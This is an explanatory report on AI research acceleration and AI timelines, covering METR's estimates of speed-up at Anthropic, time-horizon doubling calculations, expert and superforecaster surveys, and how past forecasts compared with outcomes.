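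A reliable check also helps developers train a model, as it does for programming. But this does not fully explain the gap between mathematics and AI research, because Epoch's task had a measurable result and the models still did badly. One difference is that testing a training method costs money and gives a noisy result, while checking a finished formal proof is cheap and exact. The same budget therefore allows far fewer failed attempts that researchers can learn from in AI research. Mathematicians had also already chosen the problems and stated exactly what would count as a solution, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, much as in METR's tests of research judgement.

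The models also differed. Many of the proofs came from OpenAI systems released or used in the autumn, while the agents in the two research tests mostly ran on models from earlier in the year. Repeating the Kirgis and Epoch tests with the systems that produced the proofs would show how much of the gap in results comes from the task. AI may still be able to have original ideas. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, said that OpenAI's proof of it contains a completely new construction.

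### How much faster Anthropic's researchers work

AI can speed up research without doing all of it. In July 2026, METR (2026) set out a way to infer the speed-up at Anthropic from the code its staff produce, which had risen eightfold on average. An eightfold rise in code does not mean that research is eight times faster, since researchers also read, discuss and choose experiments. METR connects the quantities with two formulas:

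U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here U is the overall speed-up, M is the rise in code output (8), and g is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding. The share of working time that went on coding before AI is β. The number σ describes how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, with higher values meaning more easily. When σ is exactly 1, the formulas reduce to U = M^β. Solving them for a range of values gives these speed-ups:

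| Time spent coding before AI | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One third | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Half | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The value of σ is very hard to measure, but METR explains that it hardly matters here because the number 8 happens to be close to e² (about 7.4). The share of time spent coding matters much more.

The estimate also depends on how much of the eightfold rise was useful code. Among the GitHub developers discussed earlier, AI multiplied lines of code far more than finished releases. If useful code at Anthropic rose only threefold, and researchers had spent a third of their time coding, the speed-up would be between 1.3 and 1.5. The formulas could also underestimate the speed-up, because they assume that AI doesn't speed up the rest of the work.

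People's own estimates are in the same range. Respondents to METR's May survey thought that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, and they expected that factor to rise to 2.5 a year later. This is only mild support for the calculation, because developers badly misjudged their own speed in METR's first trial.

σ barely affects the present estimate, but it strongly affects how large the speed-up could become. If σ is 0.5 and coding used to take a third of the time, even instant, free code would make research only 2.25 times faster, and Anthropic would already be close to that limit. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit. The value of σ depends on whether running many more experiments can compensate for choosing them poorly. It did not in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where the agents ran hundreds of experiments and answered neither question.

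## Forecasts of when AI will outperform professionals

Forecasts of when AI will outperform professionals range from 2027 to the second half of this century. Forecasters differ partly because they are predicting different events, and partly because they disagree about how far progress in programming will carry over to other work and how much AI will speed up its own development.

### The event behind each date

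The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents an April and May 2026 survey of a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public. The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that a commercially available AI system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do better than these professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

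The median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply only a 40% chance by 2050 (50% of 80%) and an even chance by the late 2050s. Even with the assumption, the experts were very unsure of the timing, putting a quarter of the probability before about 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

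An older survey shows how much the wording of a question can change the forecast. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined answers gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet the researchers put it 69 years later.

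Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that defines most of its milestones by what an AI company would choose to do. The first forecast below is the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The other two date from November.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
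|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI does virtually all tasks better than top human experts, so it can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

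The November forecast of a superhuman researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. Such a system might be bad at law or accountancy, so a date of 2027 for it does not contradict a date of 2050 for every occupation. The forecasts do conflict on the last milestone. Lifland and colleagues give AI a substantial chance of beating the top experts before 2028, while the median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance that it will beat the 90th percentile, which is easier, by 2039. The definitions cannot explain that gap, but timing might explain some of it, because the panel answered before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and before METR published the study that most influenced Lifland and colleagues.

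Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but less far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that does almost everything better than people, which is closer to the last milestone in the table than to the second.

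### Extending the time horizon

The simplest way to get a date is to assume that the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. If H₀ is today's horizon, H* is the target and d is the doubling time in months, the wait in months is

t = d × log₂(H*/H₀)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the two horizons. METR estimates a horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A target of one working month, or 167 hours, is 10.4 times as long, which is 3.4 doublings. These would take about 12 months at one doubling every 3.6 months, the rate reported this autumn, or about 24 months at METR's original rate of one every seven months.

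METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the calculation needs repeating with both ends. GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours is a newer starting point. The dates below are calculated from April 2026 for Mythos Preview and September 2026 for Astra.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | One every 3.6 months | One every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 15 months (July 2027) | 30 months (October 2028) |
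| Mythos Preview, 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 months (April 2027) | 24 months (April 2028) |
| Mythos Preview, 55 hours | 1.6 | 6 months (October 2026) | 11 months (March 2027) |
| GPT-6 Astra, 40 hours | 2.1 | 7 months (April 2027) | 14 months (November 2027) |

Astra's horizon fits the faster rate better. Starting from 16 hours in April, doubling every 3.6 months gives 42 hours by September, while doubling every seven months gives 26. This is only weak evidence for the faster rate, because Astra's result may have helped set the 3.6-month figure. The 55-hour starting point looks too high, because a stronger model scored lower five months later.

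The 40-hour estimate is newer than the Mythos Preview estimate but no more reliable, because it relies on estimated human times for the long tasks. An error in the starting point has a limited effect on the forecast. If every human time were off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler tested, the date would move by about four months at the faster doubling rate and eight at the slower one. An error in the doubling time matters more for distant targets because it affects every doubling along the way. Reaching a horizon of a full working year from Astra's 40 hours takes 5.6 doublings, which would happen around the middle of 2028 at the faster rate and around the end of 2029 at the slower one.

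All the dates in the table assume a 50% success rate. Horizons at 80% success have been four to six times shorter, so closing the gap would take another 2 to 2.6 doublings. An agent that completes month-long software tasks 80% of the time would therefore arrive seven to nine months later than the table shows at the faster doubling rate, and 14 to 18 months later at the slower one.

### From month-long tasks to all knowledge work

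The formula needs a target in hours, so a forecaster who uses it to predict when AI will automate all knowledge work has to decide separately what time horizon would be enough. METR's data can't be used to determine that horizon, because its tasks cover so few fields.

Even within programming, it is unclear what METR time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list this among the "huge weaknesses" of their earlier forecasting method, which relied on those horizons. They now prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

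Cotra suggests that long projects may be collections of shorter tasks. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding how the whole thing fits together. Eighty hours is only one doubling from Astra's 40, but consistent success is much harder than success half the time.

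The target could also be very long or have no clear meaning. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months require collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon on such self-contained tasks might therefore be able to write a very large program alone but be unable to run a three-year project with a dozen colleagues and a client whose requirements keep changing. The trend could also vary considerably depending on which long tasks are chosen, even if each choice is reasonable.

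Applying the same formula to fields other than programming gives dates that depend heavily on a growth rate nobody has measured for most occupations. Suppose an occupation depends on a skill in which the AI horizon is 48 minutes, 50 times shorter than Astra's. METR once found a gap of about this size for operating a computer by screen and mouse. Reaching a horizon of one working month would take 7.7 doublings. If the skill improved as fast as programming, that would happen in early 2029. If its horizon doubled every 20 months, the pace of Tesla's self-driving software, it would happen in 2039.

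A forecast about every occupation also depends on the one where AI takes longest to outperform professionals. AI could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in 99 out of 100 occupations, and the event that the Forecasting Research Institute described would still not have occurred. The median expert on its panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, about 20 years before the median date for outperforming professionals in every occupation.

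### The case for an early date

The simplest argument for an early date is the trend in time horizons, which have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. An agent that can do a month of programming could take over a lot of people's work without matching them at everything. On this view, anyone who predicts a later date has to explain why the growth should stop.

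*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the speedup in progress in 2024 to developers beginning to expand reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small share of their computing. They could increase that share rapidly for a while, but once it was large, further increases would cost as much as any other expansion. The post therefore predicts a return in 2026 or 2027 to doublings every seven months. It also predicts that growth in total computing will slow after 2030, when continuing at the same pace would cost trillions of dollars.

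The slowdown had not appeared by September 2026, though the period the post gave for it runs for another year. A return to the slower rate starting in September would delay the date for month-long programming tasks by only seven months, but it would delay a target ten doublings away by almost three years.

The earliest forecasts rest on the argument that AI is starting to speed up AI research. Each generation of models would help researchers build the next one sooner, so the doubling time would keep shrinking. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, which would lengthen the doubling time. The table shows how long six and ten doublings take if the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the same time or 10% more time than the one before. Six doublings would raise Astra's 40 hours to about 15 working months, and ten would raise it to about 20 working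 years.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Six doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 17 months | 23 months |
| The same | 22 months | 36 months |
| 10% longer | 28 months | 57 months |

Feedback makes a modest difference over the first few doublings and a large one later. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 36 months, so the pattern cannot continue indefinitely. It may end when researchers run out of computing for experiments or tasks that a time horizon can sensibly describe.

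The main evidence that this feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, in line with 2 to the power 0.8. They point out that staff would normally have to become more than 1.7 times as productive to speed up progress this much, because research also needs computing for experiments.

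That estimate is uncertain enough to change the forecast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. If the estimate were 1.4 instead of 2, the part due to AI would be about 1.3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

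Lifland and colleagues had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November 2026. Such a surprise could mean that the model was wrong or that the new estimate is too high. They mostly concluded that the model was wrong, and their revised methods date the superhuman AI researcher as follows:

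| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste, or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in software research speed for each point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
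| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. All of them extrapolate from recent trends, and several rely on METR's assessment or on data from Anthropic. If progress was unusually fast in the past year, most of the dates are too early. The February date also moves later when the model is made to match an estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because the speed-up then rises to 1.7 more slowly than in most of its simulations. The simpler methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could instead be too late.

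### The case for a later date

Many of the reasons for expecting a longer wait concern work that is hard to score. In its November tests, METR found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In September, before finishing its fuller assessment of Anthropic, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

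Judgement may be improving quickly too, since METR rated the agents' best evaluation designs higher than those of a year earlier. It may also matter less if agents can test many more ideas. But judgement is still one of the things the 2027 forecasts depend on most. In the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, AI's research taste in September 2026 typically equals that of a median researcher, which is hard to reconcile with the agents' failure to produce one useful evaluation design. If their taste is much lower, either the speed-up comes mainly from faster coding and experiments, which could soon reach a limit, or METR has overestimated the speed-up.

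Missing context is another reason to expect a delay. Naam estimates that METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's own work. If that estimate is right and the gap stays constant, the same growth would arrive about five doublings later, which is a year and a half at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would lengthen the delay over time. Longer memory and access to company files might help models catch up, but some of what experienced employees know is not written down.

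AI could take much longer to master the last few tasks in an occupation than the rest. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research reply that a superhuman AI researcher would work on those tasks too. Mowshowitz expects that once AI can take over AI research, AI that can do everything will follow quickly. This is plausible where the obstacle is a poor training method, but less convincing where the only way to learn is to wait. For example, a lawyer may not find out for years whether a contract holds up in court, and faster AI research would not make the verdict come sooner.

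Slow adoption is often part of the same argument, but it mainly affects when AI changes jobs rather than when it can outperform professionals. A hospital that takes five years to approve a system delays the system's effect on jobs, even if the system could already outperform the staff. Someone could therefore accept a 2027 date for superhuman AI researchers and still expect most offices to look familiar in 2030. Adoption also affects ability, because developers learn how a system fails in an unfamiliar profession only once people there start using it.

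### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The record was then about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case progress had sped up. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

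Cotra's revised guess was over 100 hours. Astra reached the 80th percentile of the January forecast with more than three months of the year left, but if the record time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 80 hours by the end of December. The revised guess may therefore be slightly too high, though METR may be unable to measure horizons that long.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey began to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure almost that high for Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes. The panel expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters expected this in 2028. It may already have happened in September 2026, because Astra's 80% horizon is between seven and ten hours if it has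 the usual relation to its 50% horizon.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what those leaders predicted would take six months took six to 18 months.

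Todd's own forecasts show how large the errors could be:

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Both forecasts were more optimistic than most. Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also misjudged how scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 10% to 20% as it took to rise from 2% to 4%, so a forecaster who expects another two-point gain will be far too low.

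AI researchers made a larger error about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, although formal validation of the result could take several years. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

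The scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), erred in the other direction, by predicting progress that was too fast. It describes AI automating coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Its authors thought that year the most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the same events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading a scenario they had helped write, but self-interest is unlikely to explain a score that counts against it.

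The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues now estimate that AI's contribution to research speed is five months ahead of the scenario, even though most of the measured abilities are behind it. Either AI has become useful to researchers at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed, or METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high.

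Members of the AI Futures Project have also changed their forecasts often. FutureSearch, which tracks individual forecasters, notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November thought one likely in 2027. Revisions of a year or more within a few months suggest that new evidence could move the dates just as far again.

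These results are a reason to take early dates more seriously, though a weaker one than the number of misses suggests. Most of the forecasts failed because progress sped up after 2024 and stayed fast, so the misses are closer to one large surprise than a dozen separate ones. They also mainly concern benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Most also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, a much smaller miss than in mathematics.

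The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has barely changed its longer-range views. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Three-quarters stayed within one point of their first answer. The experts' average rose by 0.2 points and the superforecasters' by 0.4, while AI passed several of the levels that forecasters had predicted for the end of 2026.
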